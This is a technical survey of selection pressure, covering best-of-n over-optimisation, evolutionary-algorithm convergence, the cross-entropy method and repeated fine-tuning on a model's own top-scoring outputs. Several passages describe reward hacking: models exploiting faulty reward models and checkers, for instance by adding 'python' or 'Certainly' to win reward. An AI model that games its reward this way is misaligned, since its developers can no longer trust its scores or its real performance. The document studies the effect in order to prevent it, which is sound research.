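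The two results are compatible because only average true reward takes the size of a win into account. The proof by Huang and colleagues depends on rare outputs that greatly affect average true reward but hardly change the win rate. If a method gives slightly better answers to 99 users and dangerous advice to one, its win rate could be 99% even if average true reward falls. Win rate suits comparisons of writing style, but average true reward is the better measure where rare mistakes do serious harm. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by both.

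Both papers also report that best-of-n over-optimises when n is too large. Sriraman and Block instead propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M. This is truncation selection, and M sets the pressure. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the program picks at random from the top 100. Drawing more outputs with the same M doesn't increase the pressure, so the guaranteed win rate doesn't decline as N grows.

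The guarantees are too loose to set n or M, so developers still need labels or experiments to choose the setting. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, but if a reward model ranks one pair in ten wrongly, the first term of the guarantee for best-of-n is 1.15 at n = 5, ignoring constant factors. Sriraman and Block note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the pessimistic method on accuracy or on the number of draws. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs a method that can't get worse with more draws.

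### Correcting the scores

Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual outputs, a method they call caution. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's activations at one layer, using the answering model's ordinary outputs. The second network predicts poorly on outputs unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error measures how unusual an output is. They subtract a multiple of this error from each output's proxy reward and select the output with the highest result. Training the second network requires only prompts and sampled outputs, not labels.

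The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers at the best n and at n = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty transfers.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best and final | MATH-500, best and final | BIG-Bench Hard, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
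| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most ordinary output and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. OASST apparently did more harm than good on these two tests, so the results show that avoiding odd outputs helps, but not that the penalty recovers useful information from a poor reward model. Part of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard may come from avoiding outputs without a usable answer. When the model's ordinary answer is wrong, preferring ordinary outputs could reject a rare correct answer.

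Accuracy also depends on the weight of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 draws was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up four fifths. The best weight would probably be lower with a better reward model, so a developer would need some labels to choose it. When the second network was trained to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at 512 draws.

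Another way to correct the scores is to use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each output. The developer can average the scores, or take the lowest so that an output ranks highly only if every model scores it highly. Averaging reduces the errors that each model makes independently but leaves the errors they share.

Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, and each reward model has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, half of which is shared across the models. Best-of-16 then raises the true reward by 1.25 with one reward model and by 1.40 with an average of five. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it by 1.44, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. If all the reward models overrate long answers, selection will still favour length.

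Gui and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation in some settings. They also cite *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Removing an error that the ensemble's members share requires new information, such as fresh labels on the selected outputs, which developers can collect between rounds of training.

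## Selection pressure, premature convergence and population structure in evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm selects again in every generation, so the effects of even mild selection pressure accumulate. To avoid premature convergence, engineers try to predict how long a population will keep its variety, and they have found several ways to preserve that variety for longer. Slower convergence isn't always better, though, because some searches fail when selection is too weak or the population is too large.

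### How quickly one candidate takes over

Rudolph defines takeover time as the expected number of iterations of a selection method until copies of the best individual fill the population, starting from a single copy. The calculation excludes mutation and recombination.

For tournament selection, let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best individual. A tournament of size s has a winner from this group only if all s entrants belong to it, which has probability Q^s. So Q becomes Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. In a population of N, Q starts at 1 − 1/N. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, count the takeover as complete when only one other individual is left, so that Q = 1/N. Solving for t gives approximately

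takeover time = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

With N = 1,000, this is about 13 generations for tournaments of two and about 4 for tournaments of eight. The time grows slowly with population size, so tournaments of two still take only about 24 generations with a million individuals.

Truncation selection is simpler. If the program keeps the top fraction t, each survivor leaves 1/t copies on average. Lecture slides titled *Evolutionary Computing* credit Goldberg and Deb with the resulting formula:

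takeover time = ln N / ln(1/t)

If each generation keeps the top tenth of a population of 1,000 and copies the survivors equally to refill it, a single best individual grows to 10 copies, then 100, then 1,000, so it takes over the population in three generations. Keeping the top half instead takes about ten generations.

Proportional selection can be far slower. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 6,900 generations for a population of 1,000. As good individuals multiply, the average fitness approaches the best fitness, so the best individual's advantage almost disappears. Tournament and truncation selection depend only on rank, so they maintain selection pressure even when the differences in fitness are tiny.

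At the other extreme, the Genitor algorithm creates one child at a time and deletes the worst member of the population to make room. Even if parents are chosen at random, this deletion alone multiplies the number of copies of the best individual by about 2.7 per N children, where N is the population size. When Genitor also favours high-ranking parents, the factor can reach 7.4. Goldberg and Deb suspected that this rapid growth caused premature convergence, and that Genitor's designer had turned to large or multiple populations to compensate.

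These formulas describe averages, so the best individual can still be lost by chance. In a large population with tournaments of two, it gets two copies on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that it enters no tournament and so leaves no copies. With tournaments of eight, the chance is 0.03%. Many algorithms prevent this by always carrying the best individual over unchanged, which is called elitism.

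### How quickly a whole search converges

Takeover time describes how selection picks the best of a fixed set of candidates. A real search has to build candidates better than those it started with, which takes longer. The standard model of such a search uses an easy problem called OneMax, in which the fitness of a string of ones and zeros is its number of ones.

Let p be the share of ones in the population and ℓ the length of the strings. If recombination keeps the digits independent, the number of ones per string has a standard deviation of √(ℓp(1−p)). Selection with intensity I raises the average by I standard deviations, so p rises by

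I × √(p(1−p)) / √ℓ

in each generation. Starting from p = 0.5, the solution is a section of a sine curve that reaches p = 1 after

convergence time = (π / 2I) × √ℓ

Sastry and Goldberg report that the formula also works when small groups of digits contribute separately to fitness. For strings of 100 digits, it predicts about 28 generations with tournaments of two and about 9 with truncation to the top tenth.

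| Selection | Takeover time, population of 1,000 | Selection intensity | Convergence time, 100 digits | Variance of normal scores left after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of 2 | 13 | 0.56 | 28 | 68% |
| Tournaments of 8 | 4 | 1.42 | 11 | 37% |
| Top half | 10 | 0.80 | 20 | 36% |
| Top tenth | 3 | 1.75 | 9 | 17% |

The last column shows how much narrower the scores become in one round. For truncation, the share of variance that remains is 1 − I(I − z), where z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean. For the top half, z is 0 and I is 0.80, which leaves 36%. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and I is 1.75, which leaves 17%. Tournaments of eight leave about as much variance as truncation to the top half, but raise the mean by nearly twice as much. A few weak individuals still get through a tournament, whereas truncation removes everything below the cut-off.

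In OneMax, recombination reverses most of this loss. The strings start with an average of 50 ones and a variance of 25. Truncation to the top tenth cuts the variance to about 4. But the selected strings have their ones in different places, so once recombination has shuffled the digits thoroughly, the variance returns to about 24. Selection narrowed the range of scores but left most of the variation in the digits intact. The search has a problem when the digits become identical across the population, because recombining identical strings produces nothing new.

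Noise in the fitness scores slows convergence. Sastry and Goldberg multiply the convergence time by

√(1 + noise variance / fitness variance)

As in the breeder's equation, only part of the parents' advantage is real. If the two variances are equal, the factor is 1.41, and the 28 generations become about 39. The required population size grows by the same factor, so the total number of evaluations doubles. The formula is approximate, partly because noise of a fixed size matters more as the population's own variance shrinks.

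It also assumes that the program draws the noise afresh at every evaluation. A string that scores too high by chance then passes on its digits but not the error, so the errors tend to cancel over several generations. If the error is instead fixed for each string, every copy of an overrated string gets the same inflated score, and selection keeps favouring it, which makes the error more common as the generations go on.

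### How useful variants disappear

The best of 1,000 random binary strings with 100 digits has about 66 ones. If its copies took over the population immediately, its 34 zeros would spread along with the ones. Goldberg and Deb call this a spurious association, in which a poor digit becomes universal because it happened to be in an otherwise good string. Digits that contribute little to fitness are most at risk, because differences elsewhere in the string hide their effect until late in the search.

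Strong selection also loses rare variants before they can prove useful. If 10 of 1,000 individuals carry a variant that does not yet affect fitness, and only the top tenth become parents, there is about a 35% chance that none of the carriers is among them. If the top half become parents, the chance is about 0.1%. The lost variant might have been valuable in combination with another, but the combination can form only while both exist.

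Mutation can bring back a lost variant, but this may take a very long time. If each of 100 digits has a one-in-100 chance of flipping, about one child in 270 has a particular digit flipped and nothing else changed, which is often enough for OneMax. If five digits improve fitness only when all of them change together, about one child in 26 billion has exactly those five flipped. Goldberg and Deb point out that the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of digits that must change at once, and they doubt that fast takeover followed by repair through mutation is practical in general.

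A population can lose its variety through genetic drift, even without selection pressure. When all individuals are equally fit, some still leave several copies by chance and others leave none. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measured this effect by giving every string the same fitness and running selection with no mutation or recombination. With 100-digit strings and roulette-wheel selection, which draws each parent independently, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or about twice the population size.

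These times are much longer than a takeover of three or thirteen generations, so drift matters most when selection is weak or the population is small. Drift also depends heavily on how parents are drawn. Roulette-wheel selection leaves about 37% of individuals without a copy each time. Stochastic universal sampling gives every equally fit individual exactly one copy, and in the same experiments it had not produced a uniform population after 100,000 generations. *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* measures drift another way, by the fall in the variance of fitness. With N independent random draws, an average of 1/N of the variance disappears per generation.

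Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, prove that a larger population can be useless against premature convergence. They studied an algorithm that picks a random parent, mutates it, and deletes the worst individual, on the function with two hills, one leading to all zeros and the other to all ones. Earlier proofs had assumed that individuals on one hill take over the population only when both groups have nearly reached their peaks. Corus and colleagues show that the takeover happens soon after the start, after which the algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time to find both peaks, even if the population size grows as a large power of the string length.

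They propose choosing the worst individual as the parent. All attempts at improvement then go to the worst individuals, so both groups climb together, while the deletion rule still keeps the best strings found so far. With a population somewhat larger than the string length, the algorithm finds both peaks efficiently. But if the worst individual is on a minor peak it can't leave, the algorithm will keep choosing it. Corus and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a few individuals at random and choosing the worst of those. On standard test problems in logic and packing, this found better solutions than choosing parents at random.

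### Islands and grids

Another remedy is to limit which individuals compete with each other. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) mentions two versions, selection within separate subpopulations and selection within small neighbourhoods.

Separate subpopulations are usually called islands. Each one runs its own evolutionary algorithm, and every so often a few individuals migrate to another island. Suppose a thousand individuals live on ten islands of 100, arranged in a ring, and each island sends a copy of its best individual to the next one every 20 generations. With tournaments of two, a takeover within one island lasts about 9 generations. The best individual needs nine migrations to reach the last island, so it takes over the whole population in roughly 190 generations, compared with 13 if all thousand compete together. (This assumes that no migrant is lost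 and that no island finds anything better in the meantime.)

Selection inside each island is as strong as before, but different islands can settle on different solutions, and migration lets recombination combine them. Goldberg and Deb accept this as an explanation of why multiple populations helped Genitor, but warn that it isn't a general cure. If the useful digits of two solutions are scattered through the string, recombination is unlikely to cut in the right places.

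In a cellular genetic algorithm, each individual occupies one cell of a grid and competes only with its neighbours. *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms* (Simoncini, Collard and colleagues, 2008) uses a 20 by 20 grid with its opposite edges joined, where each cell's neighbourhood is itself and the four cells next to it. A good solution can advance only one cell per generation, and the farthest cell is 20 steps away, so it needs at least 20 generations to take over the grid. If any of the 400 individuals could compete with each other in tournaments of two, takeover would take about 11 generations.

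Simoncini, Verel and colleagues (2011), in *Centric Selection*, summarise the difference as exponential growth in an unstructured population and quadratic growth on a grid. On a grid, copies can spread only from the edge of the area they already occupy. The grid's shape also matters. On a 4 by 100 grid, which also has 400 cells, the farthest cell is 52 steps away.

In the 2008 experiments, even the grid converged too fast. The task was to assign facilities to locations so that heavy traffic travelled short distances, a problem with many local optima. With ordinary tournaments of two, circles of identical solutions grew until they met, and recombination could produce something new only along their borders. By generation 1,000, copies of one solution filled the grid.

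The researchers then weakened selection in two ways. In one, the worse of two neighbours won the tournament with a set probability. In the other, neighbours to the north and south were more likely to be drawn than those to the east and west, so solutions spread mainly along columns. As selection weakened, results improved up to a point and then got worse. Selection was surprisingly weak at the best settings, with the worse neighbour winning 80% to 85% of the time. Good solutions still survived because a child replaced the occupant of a cell only if it was fitter. The table gives the average takeover times, in generations, at the best setting of each method.

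| Number of facilities | Takeover, weakened tournament | Takeover, directional selection | Method with the better average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79.6 | 65.7 | Weakened tournament |
| 40 | 70.4 | 75.3 | Directional selection |
| 49 | 70.4 | 65.7 | Directional selection |

The two methods worked best at different takeover times, so takeover time was not all that mattered. The better method was the slower one in two cases and the faster one in the third. The differences in quality were statistically significant but under 0.2%, so takeover time seems to be a decent guide to the right range but not to the exact setting.

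*Centric Selection* offers an explanation based on which individuals mate. The chance of producing a new best solution depends on whether the parents are two copies of the current best, one copy and a different individual, or two individuals that both differ from it. These chances vary from problem to problem, and selection pressure only controls how many matings of each kind take place. If mixed pairs are the most productive, the best pressure keeps their number high for as long as possible, which requires copies of the current best to spread through the population, but not rapidly.

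The population structure can also change during a run. Whitacre let the network of neighbours rewire itself as the population evolved, and reports that this performed much better than both grids and unstructured populations.

### When weak selection or a large population does harm

Mutation damages good strings as well as improving bad ones. If each digit of a long string flips with probability 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the string's length, about 37% of children are exact copies of their parent. In tournaments of two, a single best string gets two children on average, so it leaves about 0.74 exact copies, and without elitism the population tends to lose it. In tournaments of three, it leaves about 1.1 exact copies and can spread.

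Selection can be too weak in algorithms that replace the whole population every generation. Corus and colleagues, who otherwise argue for less pressure, cite a proof that such algorithms need exponential time on any function with a single best solution if the pressure falls below a certain level. Goldberg and Deb similarly calculate that when Genitor multiplies good strings by 7.4 each generation, they can spread even if recombination and mutation ruin 86% of the copies. Strong selection therefore suits searches in which most changes are harmful.

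Chen, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, constructed a problem where a large population causes the algorithm to fail. Strings that start with two zeros score higher than strings that start with two ones, except that a string starting with a long enough run of ones, about 23 for strings of 100 digits, beats everything else. The algorithm mutates all N parents and keeps the best N of the parents and children combined.

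A single string has a one-in-four chance of starting with two ones, and can then lengthen its run step by step without competition. In a large population, some string almost certainly starts with two zeros, and its descendants replace the other strings long before any of them completes a run of ones. The chance that no string starts with two zeros is 5.6% in a population of ten and about 3 in 10 trillion in a population of 100. Chen and colleagues prove that small populations have a reasonable chance of finding the best string, while large ones practically never find it. Running a hundred separate populations of ten would work far better than running one population of a thousand.

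The problem was designed to produce this result, so we can't infer from it how often large populations do harm in practice. The general mechanism is still plausible. A larger population samples more of the attractive dead ends, and truncation selection discards everything else as soon as the population finds one.

Sastry and Goldberg describe a less contrived trade-off, from an earlier analysis by Goldberg. For a fixed amount of computation, one large population is better when all parts of a string contribute equally to fitness, and several small ones with restarts are better when the contributions differ by exponentially growing factors. They also show that a population can be unnecessary. For OneMax with 100 digits, their formulas give about 1,140 evaluations for a population that uses recombination, while trying both values of each digit in a single string takes 101. When scores are noisy,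 however, the single-string search has to score each variant many times and average the results. The population then needs fewer evaluations because it already averages over many strings.

A larger population doesn't always drift more slowly. Gulayeva and colleagues found the opposite with a form of ranking selection in which an individual's chance of being a parent falls by a fixed percentage with each step down the ranking. With a fall of about 2% per rank, populations of 300 became uniform in an average of 292 generations, compared with 378 for populations of 40. A fixed percentage concentrates reproduction on roughly the same number of top ranks whatever the population size, so most of the additional individuals leave no children.

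### Refitting a distribution to the winners

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms fit a probability distribution to the selected candidates and draw the next generation from it, instead of recombining parents. In the simplest version for binary strings, the distribution is a list of the probabilities that each digit is a one. If seven of ten selected strings have a one in the third place, each new string will have a one there with probability 0.7.

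*Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* (Sastry, Pelikan and Goldberg, 2004) uses a version that also learns which digits belong together. It starts by treating every digit as independent, then merges the two groups whose combination most improves the description of the winners, and repeats this until no merger helps. A merger must improve the description enough to outweigh the extra probabilities it needs, which prevents the program from treating every coincidence as a rule. New strings then inherit whole groups of digits, so good combinations stay intact.

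The cross-entropy method is closely related to evolutionary algorithms and came out of research on simulating rare events. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (Moss, 2020) describes the usual version for candidates represented by continuous numbers, such as the dimensions of a part.

1. Start with a normal distribution over the possible designs.
2. Draw a sample from it, for example 100 designs, and score them.
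3. Keep the best few, perhaps ten, called the elite.
4. Set the distribution's mean and covariance to those of the elite.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is a maximum-likelihood fit. It chooses the normal distribution that minimises the cross-entropy with the elite, hence the name.

The covariance can shrink before the mean reaches a good solution. This can happen even when the score simply rises with a single number x, so that there is no false peak to get stuck on. With a very large sample, keeping the top half moves the mean up by 0.80 standard deviations and leaves 36% of the variance, so the standard deviation falls to 60% of its previous value. Each step is therefore only 60% as long as the one before, and all the steps together add up to 2.0 of the original standard deviations. If the best value lies five of those standard deviations from the start, the method will never reach it.

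Harder selection moves the mean further in this example. Keeping the top tenth moves it by a total of 3.0 standard deviations, and keeping the top 1% moves it by 3.9. The variance shrinks faster under harder selection, but the longer steps more than make up for this. Finite samples limit the advantage. Ten winners give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is too low on average. Even if the ten winners were picked at random, the variance would fall by an average of 10% per round, as it does through drift in a population of ten.

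In OneMax, shuffling the digits restored the variance after selection. A normal distribution refitted to its own best samples cannot restore variance this way, because only the mean and covariance pass to the next round. Moss therefore warns that the starting distribution must be wide enough to cover the designs of interest, and that the method can settle in a local optimum. One proposed variant replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture that has a component around each elite design, so the search can follow several promising regions at once. Another common modification is a smoothed update, which *Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) describes as a blend of the old distribution and the newly fitted one. Smoothing slows both the loss of variance and the search.

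Dambreville also gives an example in which a program never learns what to do in one of the two situations it faces. The situations, numbered 0 and 1, are equally likely, and the program chooses action 0 or 1. The payoff is twice the number of the situation plus the number of the action, so action 1 is always better. But either action pays more in situation 1 (2 or 3) than in situation 0 (0 or 1), so when the program keeps the best 10% of 100 samples, practically all come from situation 1. It learns the right action there but keeps choosing at random in situation 0, for an average payoff of 1.75 instead of 2. Truncation across prompts has the same flaw when some prompts receive higher scores than others. Ranking the samples within each situation would solve the problem here, but Dambreville notes that this is impossible when there are very many situations.

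Scoring every candidate can take a lot of computation, so Sastry and colleagues tested estimating most of the scores. In each generation, their program fully evaluated some of the new strings, used the results to estimate how much each group of digits contributes to fitness, and added up these contributions to score the rest. They treated the estimation errors as extra noise and predicted that estimating a fraction p of the scores would lengthen convergence by a factor of √(1 + p). Experiments with 100-digit OneMax and a harder, deliberately misleading problem matched this prediction until p reached about 0.75. When the program fully evaluated 5% to 15% of the strings, the search needed roughly half as many evaluations as a search without estimates. When it evaluated only the starting population and estimated every score after that, the search needed four times as many.

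## Repeated selection when the winners train the next model

The cross-entropy method draws samples, keeps the best and refits its distribution to them. Developers do much the same when they fine-tune a language model on its highest-scoring outputs and then sample from the fine-tuned model. Each round starts from the model the last one produced, so selection pressure builds up. A developer who draws at most four outputs per prompt in each round can still over-optimise within a few rounds.

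### The loop, from Llama 2 to the cross-entropy method

Meta used this loop to train the chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023, keeping one winner per prompt. It trained five successive versions, using only this method for the early ones and adding reinforcement learning later. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models trained on its winners.

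At first, Meta trained each version only on the best outputs of the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, which Meta treated as forgetting. It then added the best outputs from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

Developers can also apply the cross-entropy method directly, as de Vries, Lawrence and Dai do in *Follow the Winners* (2026). Their program stores the model's recent outputs, 2,000 of them in one experiment. It repeatedly draws a small group of C outputs from this store, selects the best K, and adjusts the model to make those more likely. With C = 2 and K = 1, the program compares two outputs and trains the model on the better one.

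In tests on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model made attempts in groups of five. Training on the best one or two from each group worked about as well as two standard forms of reinforcement learning. With the best three, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so when a group has only one or two successes, the best three include failures, which the model learns to imitate.

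If 40% of attempts succeed, 68% of groups contain fewer than three successes, so keeping three attempts from each group (K = 3) means keeping some failures. Even so, 63% of the kept attempts are successes, so a model that reproduced them exactly would still improve. De Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to finite samples. The collapse also reinforces itself, because a lower success rate leaves fewer successes to train on. At a success rate of 10%, only 17% of the kept attempts succeed with K = 3, compared with 41% with K = 1. The game determines whether an attempt succeeds, so this collapse happened without a faulty reward model.

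### Why three rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-64

Suppose the reward model stays fixed and each fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly. After one round of best-of-n, an output's quantile on the original model's scale is below u with probability u^n. In the second round, the winner is below u only if all n draws from the new model are, which has probability

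(u^n)^n = u^(n²)

Suppose each round trains a model to reproduce the previous model's best-of-n outputs exactly. If an output from the original model has probability u of scoring at or below a given reward, then after T rounds that probability is u^(n^T). T rounds of best-of-n are therefore the same as one round of best-of-n^T from the original model, and two rounds are the same as best-of-n². A knockout competition works the same way, since the winner among the winners of four groups of four is the best of all sixteen entrants. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, uses this identity to reach a large n with less compute.

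Truncation also compounds. If each round keeps the top fraction t of the current model's outputs, two rounds leave the original model's top t², and T rounds leave its top t^T. Three truncations to the top 10% are therefore equivalent to one truncation to the top 0.1%.

With exponential reweighting, the inverse temperatures (λ) of successive rounds add up, because multiplying by e^r three times is the same as multiplying by e^(3r) once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives this for the case where people choose among a very large number of outputs with probabilities proportional to e^r. If the original model's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence from that model is 0.5 nats after one round at λ = 1 and 4.5 nats after three.

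The table shows how quickly rounds of best-of-4 build up.

| Rounds | Draws per prompt so far | Equivalent single-round n | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,024 | 5.93 |

If over-optimisation begins at n = 64 in a single round, three rounds of best-of-4 reach that point after 12 draws per prompt, and any further round goes past it. Larger groups reach it in fewer rounds. A group size of 10 is at the low end of the range that Lambert reports for rejection sampling. Five rounds of best-of-10 take 50 draws per prompt and are equivalent to best-of-100,000, which is more selection than Gao and colleagues applied in their largest experiment.

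Repeating the rounds is also the only way for this kind of training to beat best-of-n because, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, one round can at most match best-of-n from the original model. *BOND* confirmed this on a summarisation task. When the model imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from a fixed starting model, its score soon levelled off, earliest for the smallest n. When the starting model was updated every 1,000 training steps, repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 kept raising the score.

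The repeated versions followed essentially the same curve of score against KL divergence as the single-round ones, as the identity predicts. But the experiment measured only the score from the reward model used in training, so we can't tell from it when true reward would have started to fall.

### Where the identity breaks down

Real training departs from the identity in several ways. For one, the developer sees only a few outputs per prompt. *BOND* uses them to estimate an output's quantile, then raises the estimate to the power n − 1 to set the output's weight. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the weight is 6% too high for n = 2, more than twice the correct value for n = 16, and about 30 times the correct value for n = 64. Running several rounds with a small n avoids raising one bad estimate to a high power.

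Fine-tuning also reproduces the winners imperfectly. In *BOND*'s experiments with n = 8, plain fine-tuning on winners raised the score more slowly than methods that combined it with a form of reinforcement learning. In practice, a round may therefore apply less selection than the identity implies.

Training on selected outputs can also do more damage than the identity implies. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that training on the best of 16 or 64 outputs requires a larger change to the model than training can make stably, so the model may collapse or overfit to a few narrow ways of reasoning. The paper proposes drawing only two outputs at a time. n^T is therefore a rough guide to how fast selection pressure builds up, and the effect in real training can be smaller or larger.

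The identity also applies to one prompt at a time, but users will ask about things that were not in the training prompts, so what the model learns from winners has to transfer. Some features transfer more easily than others. Learning that a train that leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 01:15 takes 2 hours 35 minutes helps little with another timetable, whereas numbered steps, a heading and a confident "check" can go into almost any answer. If the reward model overrates such features, they may spread to new prompts faster than correct reasoning does, and over-optimisation could begin earlier there than on the training prompts.

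### Errors that average out and errors that return

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors don't cancel out over generations, as new noise in each generation of an evolutionary algorithm tends to. In the earlier example, an output's true reward equals its quantile by score, except that the top 1% of outputs are nonsense with a true reward of 0. The model learns to produce more nonsense in each round of best-of-4, and the reward model gives that nonsense top scores again in the next round.

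Suppose instead that the scores rank outputs correctly, except that in each round a random 1% of outputs get a top score whatever their quality. The table assumes exact refitting in both cases.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Nonsense, with fixed errors | True reward, with fixed errors | True reward, with redrawn errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
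| 3 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.08 | over 0.99 |

After one round, different kinds of reward model error produce almost the same results, so a single-round test would not show which kind the model makes. With redrawn errors, about 4% of winners in every round win by accident.

A fine-tuned model rarely repeats a whole answer word for word, so the reward model's errors recur only when they are tied to features the fine-tuned model can reproduce. For example, if an answer scored too high because it was long, the next model can learn to write long answers. An error caused by an accident of wording may vanish when the next model words the answer differently.

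Experiments with automatic checkers, which mark answers right or wrong during reinforcement learning, show the same split. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. When errors are random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

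If the checker makes each mistake 20% of the time, J is 0.6, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4.

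Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In an arithmetic experiment in the same review, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A similar loophole for answers that opened with "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training.

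Redrawn noise can also be harmful, because it averages out only if it affects all options about equally. De Vries and colleagues gave their method a choice between an option with an average reward of 10 and one whose reward averaged zero but varied widely. Keeping the top results worked when the variation was small. As it grew, the second option supplied more and more of the top results, until the method did no better than choosing at random.

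### What retraining on curated samples does to the reward

Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which people choose one of n outputs, with probabilities proportional to e^r, and developers train the next model only on the chosen ones. Image generators often show a user four pictures and let them pick one, and the picked pictures can end up in later training data. With exact refitting, they prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

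((n − 1)/n) × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r the original model can reach)

The average reward rises fastest when the outputs' rewards vary most. Suppose e^r is 1 for some outputs and 2 for the rest, and people choose between two outputs at a time. If half the outputs are of the better kind, one round raises the average of e^r by 0.083. If 95% are, the increase is only 0.016. Over many rounds, the average reaches the maximum and the variance disappears. If several outputs share the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to one another, and all other outputs disappear.

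The reward in this theorem is the one used to choose outputs. If it is a proxy, the loop maximises the proxy, and the true reward may rise or fall. Ferbach and colleagues illustrate this with a generator of small images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They rewarded each image for how confident a classifier was about its class, whatever the class. This reward wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over ten rounds.

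Mixing in reference data stops the drift. When real images made up two thirds of the training data in each round of the same experiment, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose for a while before levelling off.

The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose a share c of each round's training data consists of chosen outputs and the rest is reference data. Selection makes an output at most n times as likely as it was in the previous round. If M is the largest factor by which any output can exceed its frequency in the reference data, then M can't grow beyond the solution of

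M = (1 − c) + c × n × M, which is M = (1 − c)/(1 − cn)

This works only if c, the share of the data that is chosen, is less than 1/n. With n = 4 and c = 1/6, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as in the reference data, and the KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats no matter how many rounds follow. Without reference data, four rounds of best-of-4 can make an output 256 times as likely. The same argument applies to best-of-n, since it also multiplies probabilities by at most n.

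*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to cases where some of the people choosing are careless or hostile, for instance because a rival company hired them. The average reward still rises if e^r for the ordinary users' reward has a positive covariance with e^r for the reward that guides the hostile choices. If the covariance is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, even when real data is added.

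Their result also helps explain over-optimisation across rounds. With exponential reweighting, the change in average true reward in one round is exactly

(covariance of true reward and e^(proxy reward)) / (average of e^(proxy reward))

where both are measured on the current model's outputs. The covariance can be positive in the first round, when outputs range from terrible to excellent and the reward model tells them apart. A few rounds later, most outputs score near the top. If the reward model ranks those wrongly, the covariance turns negative and true reward starts to fall, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

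Other work relaxes the assumption of a single reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves convergence results for people whose preferences differ. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose outputs are selected using one of two reward functions, picked at random for each choice. If the two favour clearly different outputs, the model keeps producing both kinds, in roughly the proportions in which the rewards are used. This preserves some variety, but the outputs still gather near the maximum of one reward or the other, so it doesn't fix over-optimisation if both rewards are faulty near their maxima.

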